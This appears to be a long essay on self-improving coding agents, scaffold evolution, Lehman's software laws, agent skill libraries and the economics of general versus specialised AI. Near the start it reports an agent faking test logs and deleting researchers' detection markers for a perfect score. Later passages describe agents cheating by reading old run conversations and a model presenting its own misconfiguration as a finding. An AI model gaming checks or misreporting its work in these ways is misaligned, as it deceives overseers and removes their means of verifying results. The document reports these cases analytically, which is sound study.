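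So getting better at coding also made the agent somewhat better at editing itself. But the agent could not edit the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive. The effect also depends on self-editing being the same kind of skill as fixing other people's bugs.

Using a benchmark to judge the agent also caused problems. The agent sometimes faked a log showing that it had run its tests and passed them. The fake log then became part of its input, and it later treated the code as tested, much as happened with NELL's cookies. When Sakana AI asked the agent to fix this problem, some versions got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect the fake logs.

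### What the successors changed

Most of the 2026 systems keep the loop and change one part of it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, so its system judges a potential parent by the scores of its whole family. Hyperagents, another successor, also lets the agent edit the rules for editing.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence the agent uses for each edit. Earlier systems generally showed the agent one failed attempt at one task, which makes it hard to tell whether the fault is general or a one-off. The Mendel machine can also compare the agent's attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. With a fixed 35-billion-weight model, this raised the score on a Polyglot subset from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley machine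 reached 77.9% from the same starting point with the same number of tests and edits.

Liu and colleagues' scaffolds also worked with other models. They took a scaffold evolved on SWE-bench Verified with the small model and gave it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, whose score rose from 45.0% to 75.0%. With the original scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored far below the small model's 68.3%, probably because it had trouble using its tools. A good part of the 30-point gain may therefore again be ability that the old software was blocking.

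A more radical change is to stop using scores during evolution. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE. In each round, the agent proposes seven changes to itself and builds each as a separate program. It then reads the code of all seven, decides which changes would work well together and writes a new version that combines them. It tests only whether the program runs and its tools work. The process took about 5 hours with one model, compared with 43 for the Darwin machine, because it didn't run hundreds of benchmark tasks.

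### Gains that don't travel

An agent can raise its benchmark score by getting better at programming or only at that benchmark. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the two are hard to tell apart when the same tasks supply the logs, guide the choice of changes and provide the final score.

Ren and colleagues measured the difference. They let the Darwin and Huxley machines evolve on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, then froze the resulting agents and tried them on two other benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the average scores over three runs were:

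| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley machines gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had evolved on and roughly nothing on other tasks. The pattern was less pronounced with a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. Both machines gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley machine gained 8 on Polyglot.

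The obvious explanation is overfitting, and a further test supports it. In a single run, Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to keep whichever of the seven programs scored best on SWE-bench Pro. Its score there rose to 91.7%, but it did worse on the other two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also found that a Huxley scaffold evolved on Polyglot lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 13.3%, while the Mendel scaffold raised it to 26.7%.

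But overfitting can't be the whole explanation. ELITE received no scores during evolution, yet it gained 25.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and only 9.3 and 5.3 on the other two. The starting agent probably had faults that hurt it more on SWE-bench Pro, so fixing them helped more there.

A new scaffold can also break things that used to work. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, set out the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent solved before the change, *r* the share of its failures that the change fixes, and *q* the share of its successes that the change breaks. Then:

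change in score = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*

If the agent solves half its tasks, a change helps when the share of failures it fixes is larger than the share of successes it breaks. If the agent solves 90%, the first share has to be more than nine times the second. An addition that helps a weak agent may therefore make a strong one worse. This is a reason to doubt that a system can keep growing by small useful steps.

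Xia and colleagues saw this happen. Their agent solved about 73 of every 100 tasks on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Meta-Harness, a system that rewrites scaffolds, had improved the agent on a separate set of tasks. On DeepSWE, its changes rescued about 13 tasks and broke about 17, so the score fell to 69%. Xia and colleagues' own method rescued the same number and broke about 10, for a score of 76.4%. (Agents are somewhat random, so a few tasks would have switched sides with no change at all.)

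Their method adds advice that appears only in certain situations. It compares a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same task, then writes guidance and a trigger for when to show it. When the agent's tests pass, for example, the scaffold may prompt it to go through the original requirements again before submitting. The method discards advice that would appear in nearly every run or that depends on one task's solution. It also needs plenty of examples. The agent's score on DeepSWE fell by 3.2 points with 25 source tasks and by 2.4 with 50, but rose by 1.2 with 75 and by 3.2 with 100.

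Xia and colleagues tested three models, each in two scaffolds and on two benchmarks, and all twelve scores rose, by between 1.1 and 7.9 points. One model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, beat Astra's published scores on both benchmarks. This doesn't quite show that better software can make up for weaker weights, because Astra had only a basic scaffold and V4.1 Flash was already within a point of it on DeepSWE.

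These gains are much smaller than the Darwin machine's 30 points, but they are better evidence of how well the engineering claim holds now. The Darwin machine began with only two tools, so it could gain a lot just by adding features that other programmers' agents already had. Xia and colleagues mention another benchmark on which a simple scaffold, even after evolving, did worse than a mature one that people had built. Once a scaffold is good, new software seems to add a few points at a time.

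### The room left

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that such gains have to run out. Suppose that an agent keeps revising its work, that a score between 0 and 1 measures the quality, and that round *t* raises the score by *g*ₜ on average. The score can't exceed 1, so:

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ 1 − starting score

An agent that starts at 0.60 has 0.40 left to gain. If it gains 0.05 each round, it can improve for at most eight rounds (0.40 / 0.05). It can keep improving forever only if the gains shrink, as in 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and so on, which add up to 0.40.

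This is true of anything with a maximum score, including a student who keeps retaking the same exam. The student's marks level off, but the student can move on to a harder exam. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that an open-ended goal might have no fixed maximum. So the inequality doesn't say much about AGI unless the model itself imposes a limit, and for that they need two assumptions:

- **New scaffolds can extend a frozen model's reach.** For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation and keep it for later rounds. It could then check patches that it had no way to check before.
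- **Every set of weights has a ceiling.** There is some level of quality that the model can't exceed with any scaffold it is able to build.

If both are true, a system with a frozen model must eventually level off, but its progress could speed up for a while first as it builds better tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that safety auditors should watch for changes to the scaffold as well as retraining.

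The first assumption seems plausible, given what Astra did when it could write code. The second is harder to assess because it includes no estimate of how high the ceiling is. A model that can write and run any program can, in principle, write one that trains another model, and then its own weights may not limit the system very much.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on a small scale. An agent had to sort descriptions of Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges. Its first version got 13.5% right. Rewriting the scaffold raised this to 50.0%, where progress stalled. The new scaffold included an old-fashioned text classifier, which learns from labelled cases by looking at short strings of characters, so the system learned from data even though the language model stayed frozen.

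Hebbar and colleagues then trained the language model itself, and accuracy rose to 70.1%. They conclude that scaffold edits mostly tidy up things like parsing and retries, while training gives a model "domain intuition" that no scaffold can. The result fits the idea of a ceiling, but it's weaker than it looks. The training rewarded the model for its results on the same test cases that produced the final score, so some of the 20 points may be overfitting. The model was also still writing classification programs, so it may have become better at programming rather than at law. *Evo²* (2026), which evolves weights and scaffold together, did report its results on held-out tasks. It solved 48.3% of them on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.0% for the Huxley machine. (AI that improves the training of other models raises larger questions, which come later.)

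Running more copies of an agent doesn't raise the ceiling either if the system picks the best answer, because it then does only as well as its best member could have done. A majority vote can do better than any one member, but only if the members fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues counted the failures of 30 agents built on two models from one company. On 23 of 55 tasks, a majority of the agents failed, and in every round there was at least one task that all 30 failed.

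### Do the gains shrink in practice?

Those 55 tasks are real software bugs from the argument's main experiment. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent four rounds to fix each one, with Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku as the model. In later rounds, depending on the run, the agent saw nothing from its previous attempt, only its last patch, or that patch and a list of the tests that still failed. They ran every combination of bug, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

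The score for each attempt was the share of tests it passed. The average gain in the best score so far was:

| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink, but they would shrink even if there were no ceiling. Once the agent has solved a task, that task adds zero to every later average gain, and the tasks that remain are the hard ones. The researchers also stopped each run as soon as it succeeded, so they never saw what further rounds would have done. And the agents couldn't rewrite their scaffolds, so the experiment didn't test whether a growing scaffold would have sustained the gains.

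The choice of model mattered much more than anything else. Haiku solved 44–49% of tasks and Sonnet solved 85–89%, where a task counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

They also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session is a series of commits (saved batches of changes) less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of changed lines tended to fall as the session went on. This could mean the agents were running out of improvements they could make.

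But commits also shrank over a session before programmers had AI tools. In 9,395 of those earlier sessions, a fitted curve puts each commit at about 0.86 times the size of the one before, compared with about 0.77 in the AI sessions. Programmers write most of the code first and then polish it, with or without a frozen model. The number of changed lines also doesn't measure quality, since a one-line fix can matter more than a thousand new lines. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that their data show a slowdown but not its cause.

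They propose an experiment that could find the cause, but they haven't run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

- **S0:** no tools.
- **S1:** the agent can run tests.
- **S2:** it can also search the code.
- **S3:** it can also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

The researchers would test every scaffold on the same tasks and continue each run through all its rounds, even after a success. They would record the gain in each round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. Coverage is the more useful measure because it helps to distinguish solving new tasks from solving the same tasks more reliably. Suppose the agent solves a task once in 20 attempts with S1 and 15 times in 20 with S2. Its ordinary score on that task rises from 5% to 75%, but the coverage stays the same because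 the agent could already solve the task with S1.

If their hypothesis is right, coverage should level off at a higher point with each scaffold that lets the model do tasks it couldn't do before, and only S3 should be able to raise that point during a run. If coverage is the same for all four scaffolds, better scaffolds only help the model do more reliably what it could already do. The gains might also shrink in the same way with every scaffold, as they did for human programmers. The usual diminishing returns from editing would then explain the data without assuming a ceiling.

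The experiment would need harder tasks than the 55 bugs. Sonnet already solved nearly nine in ten of them by the looser standard, so even a scaffold that let it solve much harder problems could have raised its score only a little.

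## Does a system become harder to extend as it grows?

A scaffold that keeps gaining tools also has more parts that can interfere with one another. When Meta-Harness rewrote a fairly good agent's scaffold, its changes broke more tasks than they fixed. The main technical objection to unlimited growth, which generalises from cases like this, is that additions should get harder as the system grows because each one has to work with everything already there.

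A system with n modules has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each module can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Suppose a programmer needs one minute to check whether two modules conflict:

| Modules | Possible pairs | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | About two working weeks |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | About four working years |

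The tenth module creates 9 new pairs of modules, and the thousandth creates 999. Some faults also appear only when three modules run together, and 1,000 modules can form about 166 million groups of three.

Programmers avoid most of this work by giving each module an interface, a fixed description of what goes in and what comes out. The hospital's drop-out predictor, for instance, gives the trial planner a single number. If every module uses five others, 1,000 modules have 5,000 connections, or about 1% of the possible pairs.

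Real programs seem to work roughly like this. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) studied 705 releases of nine open-source programs. Total coupling through shared data rose as the program grew in all nine, but fell as a share of the possible pairs in eight. Programmers also changed the inside of a function at least 15 times as often as its interface, so most changes didn't require other modules to adapt.

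An interface usually fixes the form of the data but not its meaning. Suppose the hospital retrains its predictor on patients whom nurses phoned every week. The predictor still conforms to its interface, but it now predicts that 10% of patients will drop out instead of 20%, so the planner recruits 109 patients per group instead of 123. If nobody phones the patients in the new trial and 20% drop out, only 87 per group will finish, fewer than the 98 the trial needs.

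Modules also share things that their interfaces may not mention, such as memory, computing time and the limited space in a language model's input. And some changes affect many modules at once. A new privacy law could force the hospital to alter every module that handles a patient's name, even if the programmers had separated the modules well.

### Lehman's laws

In 1969 Meir Lehman studied how IBM developed its software. He later proposed "laws of software evolution", based at first on a single operating system, OS/360. There were three laws in 1974 and eight by 1996. They apply to software that is part of some human activity and has to keep changing as the activity changes, but not to a program that can be finished, such as one that only computes square roots.

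Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, compared nine studies that tested the laws on open-source software:

| Law | In plain words | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Continuing change | People must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less useful | All nine agree |
| 2. Increasing complexity | Changes make a program harder to extend, unless someone works to prevent it | Eight disagree, at least in part |
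| 3. Self-regulation | Feedback regulates a program's growth | Mixed |
| 4. Organisational stability | The team's rate of work stays about the same | Seven disagree, at least in part |
| 5. Familiarity | Growth can't outrun people's understanding of the program | Mixed |
| 6. Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users | All nine agree |
| 7. Declining quality | Quality appears to fall unless people keep adapting the program | Mostly negative, from few tests |
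| 8. Feedback | Development is a feedback process with many levels | Mixed, from few tests |

The second law is the reason to doubt that a system can keep growing without limit, but evidence from open-source software counts against it. Linux grew at an accelerating rate for years while its functions became simpler on average. Herraiz and colleagues conclude that continued change doesn't seem to make open-source software more complex.

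That conclusion is probably too strong. The average for Linux fell because developers added many small functions, which can happen while the difficult parts get worse. Many of the studies also measured only how fast a program grew. Successful open-source projects tend to attract more developers, so a program can grow faster even if each addition takes more work. The evidence does show that rising complexity needn't stop a large program from growing.

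In 1988 a doctoral student named Pirzada found a similar split within one family of programs. The growth of commercial versions of the Unix operating system slowed, as the laws predict, while academic versions grew faster and faster. He blamed commercial pressure, which leaves less time for tidying up the code.

The computer scientist Władysław Turski put the objection into a formula in 1996. If S is the number of modules and E the effort that goes into a release, then:

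new S = old S + E/(old S)²

The growth produced by a given amount of effort is inversely proportional to the square of the system's size, which makes sense if difficulty follows the number of possible pairs of modules. If the effort per release stays constant, size grows as the cube root of the number of releases. A program with 100 modules at release 10 would then reach 200 at about release 80.

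Neamtiu and colleagues found that this curve fitted all nine of their programs fairly well when they measured time in releases, but hardly any of them when they used calendar time. Perhaps the developers had begun to release more often, with less in each release.

Seven of the nine programs did grow more slowly in lines of code as they aged, though a program like Bash, which lets people type commands to a computer, may just have needed fewer new features. Samba, a file-sharing program, grew faster as it aged, going from about 5,500 lines in 1993 to over a million in 2009. BIND, which looks up internet addresses, shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000 when its developers rewrote two components. Its growth had been slowing slightly before the rewrite and accelerated afterwards. One case can't establish much, but we would expect this result from a good clean-up if the second law is right.

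### Programs that learned until they slowed down

In the 1980s, some AI programs had a related problem with rules they had generated themselves. One of them, PRODIGY, used explanation-based learning. After solving a problem, it worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a general rule. A program that stacks blocks might learn not to put a block on one it has to move next.

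Such a rule saves time because the program no longer explores a bad option. But the program must test the rule's conditions at every decision, including all those where the rule turns out to be irrelevant. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, argued that learned rules may therefore be useless even when they are correct. This became known as the utility problem. PRODIGY estimated the value of each rule from its training problems:

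utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of testing it

For example, suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to test and saves 60 milliseconds when it applies, which is once in 50 decisions. It saves an average of 1.2 milliseconds per decision, so using it makes the program 0.8 milliseconds slower per decision. A thousand such rules would add an average of 0.8 seconds to each decision, even though every rule gives good advice. PRODIGY kept only the rules that seemed to save more time than they took to test.

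The other remedy was to make testing faster. Charles Forgy's Rete algorithm, published in 1982, combines the conditions of all the rules into one network. If 500 rules start with the condition that a block is clear, the program checks this once for all of them. It also stores earlier results, so when one block moves, it rechecks only the conditions that involve that block.

Rete could still slow down as a program learned more. In a 1995 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Robert Doorenbos examined seven programs that had each learned at least 100,000 rules. He changed the algorithm to skip parts of the network that couldn't produce a match at that moment, which removed most of the slowdown. So the utility problem was largely a fault in how programs looked up their knowledge, at least for rules of this kind. But faster matching doesn't help when a rule is wrong or when two rules lead to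 opposite actions.

### Do agent skills repeat the pattern?

An agent skill does much the same job as one of PRODIGY's rules, except that a language model reads it. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes the usual format as a folder with a main file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

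The agent loads a skill in stages. It first sees a catalogue of names and descriptions. If a skill seems relevant, the agent reads its full instructions, and it opens the skill's other files only if it needs them. An unused skill therefore adds only its catalogue entry to the model's input, but these entries add up. At 50 tokens each, a library of 1,000 skills adds 50,000 tokens before the agent starts work. A search tool that shows the agent only the twenty most promising entries would play a similar role to Rete, although it might miss the right skill, whereas Rete finds every rule that matches.

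The savings in Minton's formula can change too. A better model needs less help, so a skill may save nothing after an upgrade and still take up space. That would explain some of the skills that Brockman called "net negative" with Astra.

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines 84,200 skills from the code-sharing site GitHub and about 751,000 changes made to them between September 2025 and April 2026. Nearly all of the skills contained instructions for a procedure, but only 14.6% included scripts, and 35.2% told the agent how to check its results. Another gap was that 28.9% didn't specify when to use the skill, which makes it harder for an agent to choose correctly from a long catalogue.

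About 58% of skills changed fewer than five times after they were created, and 83% of the gaps between changes were shorter than a week, so people apparently adjusted a skill while it was new and then left it alone. The 4% with more than 20 changes were mostly packages tied to a particular software project, which had to be updated whenever the project changed. This seems to fit Lehman's first law, which holds that software in use must be continually adapted or it becomes less useful.

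Among 5,628 skills that people were actively maintaining, most changes were additions and refinements. Only 2.44% of changes reorganised a skill's structure, and 13.13% simplified a skill, for instance by deleting duplicated instructions. Huang and colleagues used a language model to label the changes, and it agreed with human labels about 82% of the time, so the 2.44% figure could easily be several times too low or too high. The skills were also less than a year old, and the researchers left out any with three or fewer recorded changes, so we can't tell from their data what a neglected skill looks like after five years.

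They did find that good intentions weren't enough. In 876 changes meant to improve security, one automatic scanner found fewer serious risks afterwards in 15% of cases and more in 12.5%. A second scanner found fewer in 11% and more in 7%. (Scanners miss things, so some of the other changes may have helped.)

### Merging skills instead of piling them up

An agent that writes its own skills can fill a library much faster than people can. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents*, describe how such a library goes wrong. Two existing systems learned conflicting skills for handling values that might be missing in a program. Some had the agent report any unchecked value as a bug, while others had it treat such values as safe because of the surrounding code. Each skill suited the project it was learned from. In another example, a skill for exploring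 code starts to cut long files short, and a skill for analysing code then fails because it needs complete files.

Their system, GSE, keeps a map of which skills depend on each other, work well together or conflict. When the agent fails at a task, GSE does the following:

1. It diagnoses the failure and proposes a change to a skill, along with any changes that related skills would then need.
2. It repeats the failed task with the change, and drops the proposal if the agent fails again.
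3. It groups proposals that address the same weakness and merges each group into a more general skill.
4. It reruns relevant old tasks and accepts the merged skill only if the results are at least as good as before.

Yang and colleagues tested GSE with two coding agents, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks were to write tests that expose real bugs and to separate real bug reports from false alarms. They always tested on a project that had contributed nothing to the skills. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how many real bugs the agent finds with how often its reports are correct.

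| Skills | Writing tests, OpenHands | Writing tests, mini-SWE-agent | Filtering reports, OpenHands | Filtering reports, mini-SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 17 written by engineers | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Learned by Trace2Skill, an earlier system | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Learned by GSE | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The engineers' skills helped the weaker agent write tests but made the stronger one slightly worse at it. They also increased tokens per task by 27%, averaged over both agents and both jobs. So the drawbacks of a library of only 17 skills, written by experienced people, could outweigh its benefits, much as Minton would have predicted. GSE's skills, by contrast, increased tokens by 21% but improved every score.

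The map and the merging both contributed. Without the map, OpenHands's score on filtering fell from 0.70 to 0.59, and without the merging and the reruns it fell to 0.54. This also helps explain why Cheng and colleagues found that a memory shared between several kinds of task was slightly worse than none. Sharing may work only if something checks each lesson against the tasks it could affect.

But neither GSE's results nor the GitHub study shows how performance changes as a library grows. A researcher could give one agent the same 100 tasks with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 skills, always including the same ten useful ones. If the scores fell, the researcher could repeat the test with those ten skills put directly into the agent's input to help find out why. If the scores then recovered, it would mean that the agent had trouble finding the right skill. If they stayed low, the other skills were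 probably interfering.

### Code that agents write for themselves

Agents can now write large programs in addition to skills. In January 2026 the makers of the coding tool Cursor had a group of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 build a web browser. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Fortune (2026) that the browser was better than anything earlier models could have made, but that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

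Google (2026) reported in May that 93 agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash had built a working operating system "from a single prompt". It could run the video game Doom, and the model calls would have cost a customer $916.92. The agents had separate roles, such as writing code, reviewing it, and looking for cheating. The last role was necessary because an earlier team had finished suspiciously fast by reading conversations left over from previous runs. Google acknowledged that the code wasn't as good as an experienced developer's and that the system lacked many standard features, including sandboxing, which stops one program from interfering with others.

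Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues object in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that outsiders can't evaluate Google's claim because Google released no code, prompt or logs. Google didn't define what it counted as human help or say how many attempts the project took. Student operating systems are easy to find online, and Google didn't report checking whether the agents had copied from them. Rabanser and colleagues also call the "single prompt" misleading, since Google mentions prompts of "many thousands of lines". That phrase comes from Google's description of how it organised the agents, so much of the text may be instructions that would also work for other projects. Google says the same team of agents also built a photo editor and a messaging app.

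Rabanser and colleagues still count the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. But even if Google's account is entirely correct, it describes how agents built a program, not how anyone maintained it. To find out whether the program gets harder to extend, someone would have to ask new agents to add the missing features one after another and see whether the tenth took more work than the first. The agents' code might be easier to extend than a person's, perhaps because it is better documented, but it might also contain many near-duplicates that all need the same repair.

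### If rewriting is cheap

Most of the evidence on ageing software comes from human programmers, who are slow and expensive. If an AI could check a pair of modules for one cent, it could check all 499,500 pairs in a 1,000-module system for about $5,000, which many companies would pay. Checking every group of three at the same price per check would cost about $1.7 million, so good interfaces would still be worth having.

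Cheap labour also helps less than it seems to if Turski's formula is right. Under the formula, a system's size grows with the cube root of total effort, so a thousand times as much effort makes it only ten times as large. Samba's growth suggests that the formula is probably too pessimistic for a program with good interfaces.

A better reply is that developers can replace the old code instead of extending it. Under the 1974 version of Lehman's first law, people keep changing a system until replacing it becomes more economical. If agents can rebuild a program for $917, that point comes much sooner, and complexity has less time to build up. OpenCog's developers started over after about 15 years, but a team with good agents might do so every month.

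But a rewrite preserves only what somebody has recorded or can test. Suppose the company's assistant sends contract summaries before 4 p.m. because a lawyer once asked for this and a programmer added a line of code. The lawyer has left, but two other departments now plan their afternoons around the summaries. If the written specification doesn't mention the rule, an agent that rebuilds the assistant from it will probably drop the rule, and the company will find out when people complain. Google's operating system avoided this problem because it had no existing users and anyone can look up what an operating system should do.

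A team that rewrites its code often would therefore need to build up specifications, tests and records of past work, and keep them consistent with each other. GSE's collection of old tasks is a small example. Most skills on GitHub have nothing comparable, and about two thirds contain no steps for checking the result, so an agent that rewrote one would have little basis for judging whether the new version still worked.

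## Does it pay to build general intelligence piece by piece?

Specifications, tests and new modules cost money, so a system can keep growing only while somebody keeps paying for it. The economic argument for the gradual route is that the money each addition brings in can help pay for the next.

Suppose a small firm spends $400,000 on a module that checks invoices and earns $200,000 a year from it after running costs. Within two years it can afford a second module. If later modules cost and earn the same, and the firm reinvests everything, its collection grows by about half each year, from one module to 58 in ten years. Real growth would be slower because firms tend to build the most profitable modules first. But the firm can fund these modules without believing in AGI or waiting for it, whereas OpenCog's backers might have had to wait until the end of the project for most of the benefit.

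Improvements also spread between firms. If one firm finds a better method for reading scanned invoices, a rival can license it, copy the idea or hire the people who came up with it, then use the method on medical records. Customers supply data too, because each invoice they correct shows a mistake the module should stop making.

A company that sells access to a general model has these advantages too. It earns money from each version, spends it on the next and learns from its rivals, and its customers generate data from every kind of work at once. So the argument from funding is a good reason to expect AGI to arrive gradually, but a weaker reason to expect it to arrive in separate pieces.

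### One training run, thousands of tasks

Training has large economies of scale. A developer pays for a training run once, no matter how many customers use the model or what they use it for. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and a specialised model for one kind of task costs $2 million. Specialised models for 100 kinds of task would cost $200 million in total, far less than the general model. The costs would be equal at 500 kinds, and at 5,000 the general model would be $9 billion cheaper.

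A new general model can also make existing products redundant. If the invoice firm expects a general model to check invoices well in 18 months, its own module would earn back only $300,000 of its $400,000 cost, so the firm shouldn't build it. People who expect better general models may therefore decide not to fund modules that would be useful today.

Robotics provides a recent case of a general model overtaking specialised ones. RoboDojo is a public benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 64.9% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model also beat "most AI systems built specifically to control robots". It improved even on robotics tasks that Anthropic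 had never explicitly trained it on. The result could worry companies that sell robot-control software, because Anthropic markets Fable mainly for coding, finance and science. However, some specialised systems are still ahead, and a simulation doesn't show how the model would perform in a warehouse.

Weaker tools can still compete on price. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in the tests that put it first on one index. Nobody will pay that much to check an ordinary invoice. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". A specialised model can also recover its cost through volume. If it costs $2 million and saves 50 cents an invoice, it breaks even after four million invoices.

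Companies therefore have good reason to split their spending among models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most work, the small Haiku 5.5 for simple high-volume jobs such as classification, and Fable for the hardest projects. But this divides the work by difficulty, not subject. Haiku is also a general model, so a company that sends it the easy jobs isn't assembling anything like Hanson's collection of modules.

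Companies also still pay for work around the models. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours. This suggests cheaper AI hasn't removed the cost of fitting it into a business, though clients may be using AI in projects that were already bigger.

### Make or buy?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms do some work themselves when they could buy everything on the market. His answer was transaction costs, which would also limit a patchwork of agents. By this reasoning, now standard in economics, a firm should do work itself when those costs exceed the extra cost of organising it internally.

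In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies this "make versus buy" question to AI, in response to Drexler's proposal for a network of services. He writes that firms tend to do better making things in-house if those things need tight coordination with the firm's central choices or if it's hard to write a useful contract for them. Otherwise, "smaller tends to be more efficient".

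The company's assistant has parts of both kinds. Its legal database can stay separate because it takes a query and returns a record, and the company can easily tell whether the supplier has delivered. Deciding which risks in a contract deserve a mention depends on everything else in the contract and on what the reader already knows. Nobody could write a complete specification for that judgement, so it belongs inside whatever model reads the contract.

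Hanson's critics think AI will involve a lot of work of the second kind. Peter McCluskey, for example, suggests that modularity matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software. Hanson replies that people have long overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms, and that beginners make the same mistake about large unstructured software systems. He accepts that trained models have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but expects systems of much larger scope to need a lot more of it.

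So far, trained models have absorbed more than Hanson seems to have expected, including translation. But a system's boundary doesn't have to match a firm's. Thousands of companies pay to use the same large model instead of training their own, so a market can contain one enormous part and many small ones. Firms are also large partly for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Hanson mentions the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them.

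### Waiting for the last part

A system that can do most of a job may still be worth little, because one bad step can spoil the whole job, as with the ten-step court filing. For a job with 20 independent steps, the odds are:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Improving one part is worth more when the other parts work well. If 19 of a job's 20 steps each work 95% of the time, raising the twentieth from 95% to 100% increases the job's success rate by about 2 percentage points. If the other 19 each work 99% of the time, the same improvement adds about 4 points.

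The people who build the first modules should therefore find them hard to sell as a complete service. They can usually sell them as tools, with a person doing the other steps. But the person then limits how much time the tools can save. If software instantly does 90% of a 40-hour job, four hours remain, so the job gets at most ten times faster. In general:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that remains)

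Removing 99% of the work would allow a hundredfold speed-up. Saving the first 36 hours was well worth it, but removing the last few hours makes an enormous difference to how many jobs a firm can finish in a year.

The calculation overstates the value of partial automation if the person has to check the software's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real tasks from their research group and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count every such result as a failure, because a manager would have rejected it or sent it back.

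In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. One bad setting spoiled a report whose other parts might have been fine, and anyone relying on the report would have had to recheck the experiment to find the mistake.

A task can also stop needing a person quite abruptly. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The other tasks still need a person. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer or cheaper models tested in November met the standard for an employee.

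### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can complete paid work from start to finish. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. An agent's work counts only if human judges consider it at least as good as the professional's.

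| Date | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5) | 15.8% |
| November 2026 (Fable 5.2) | 41.3% |

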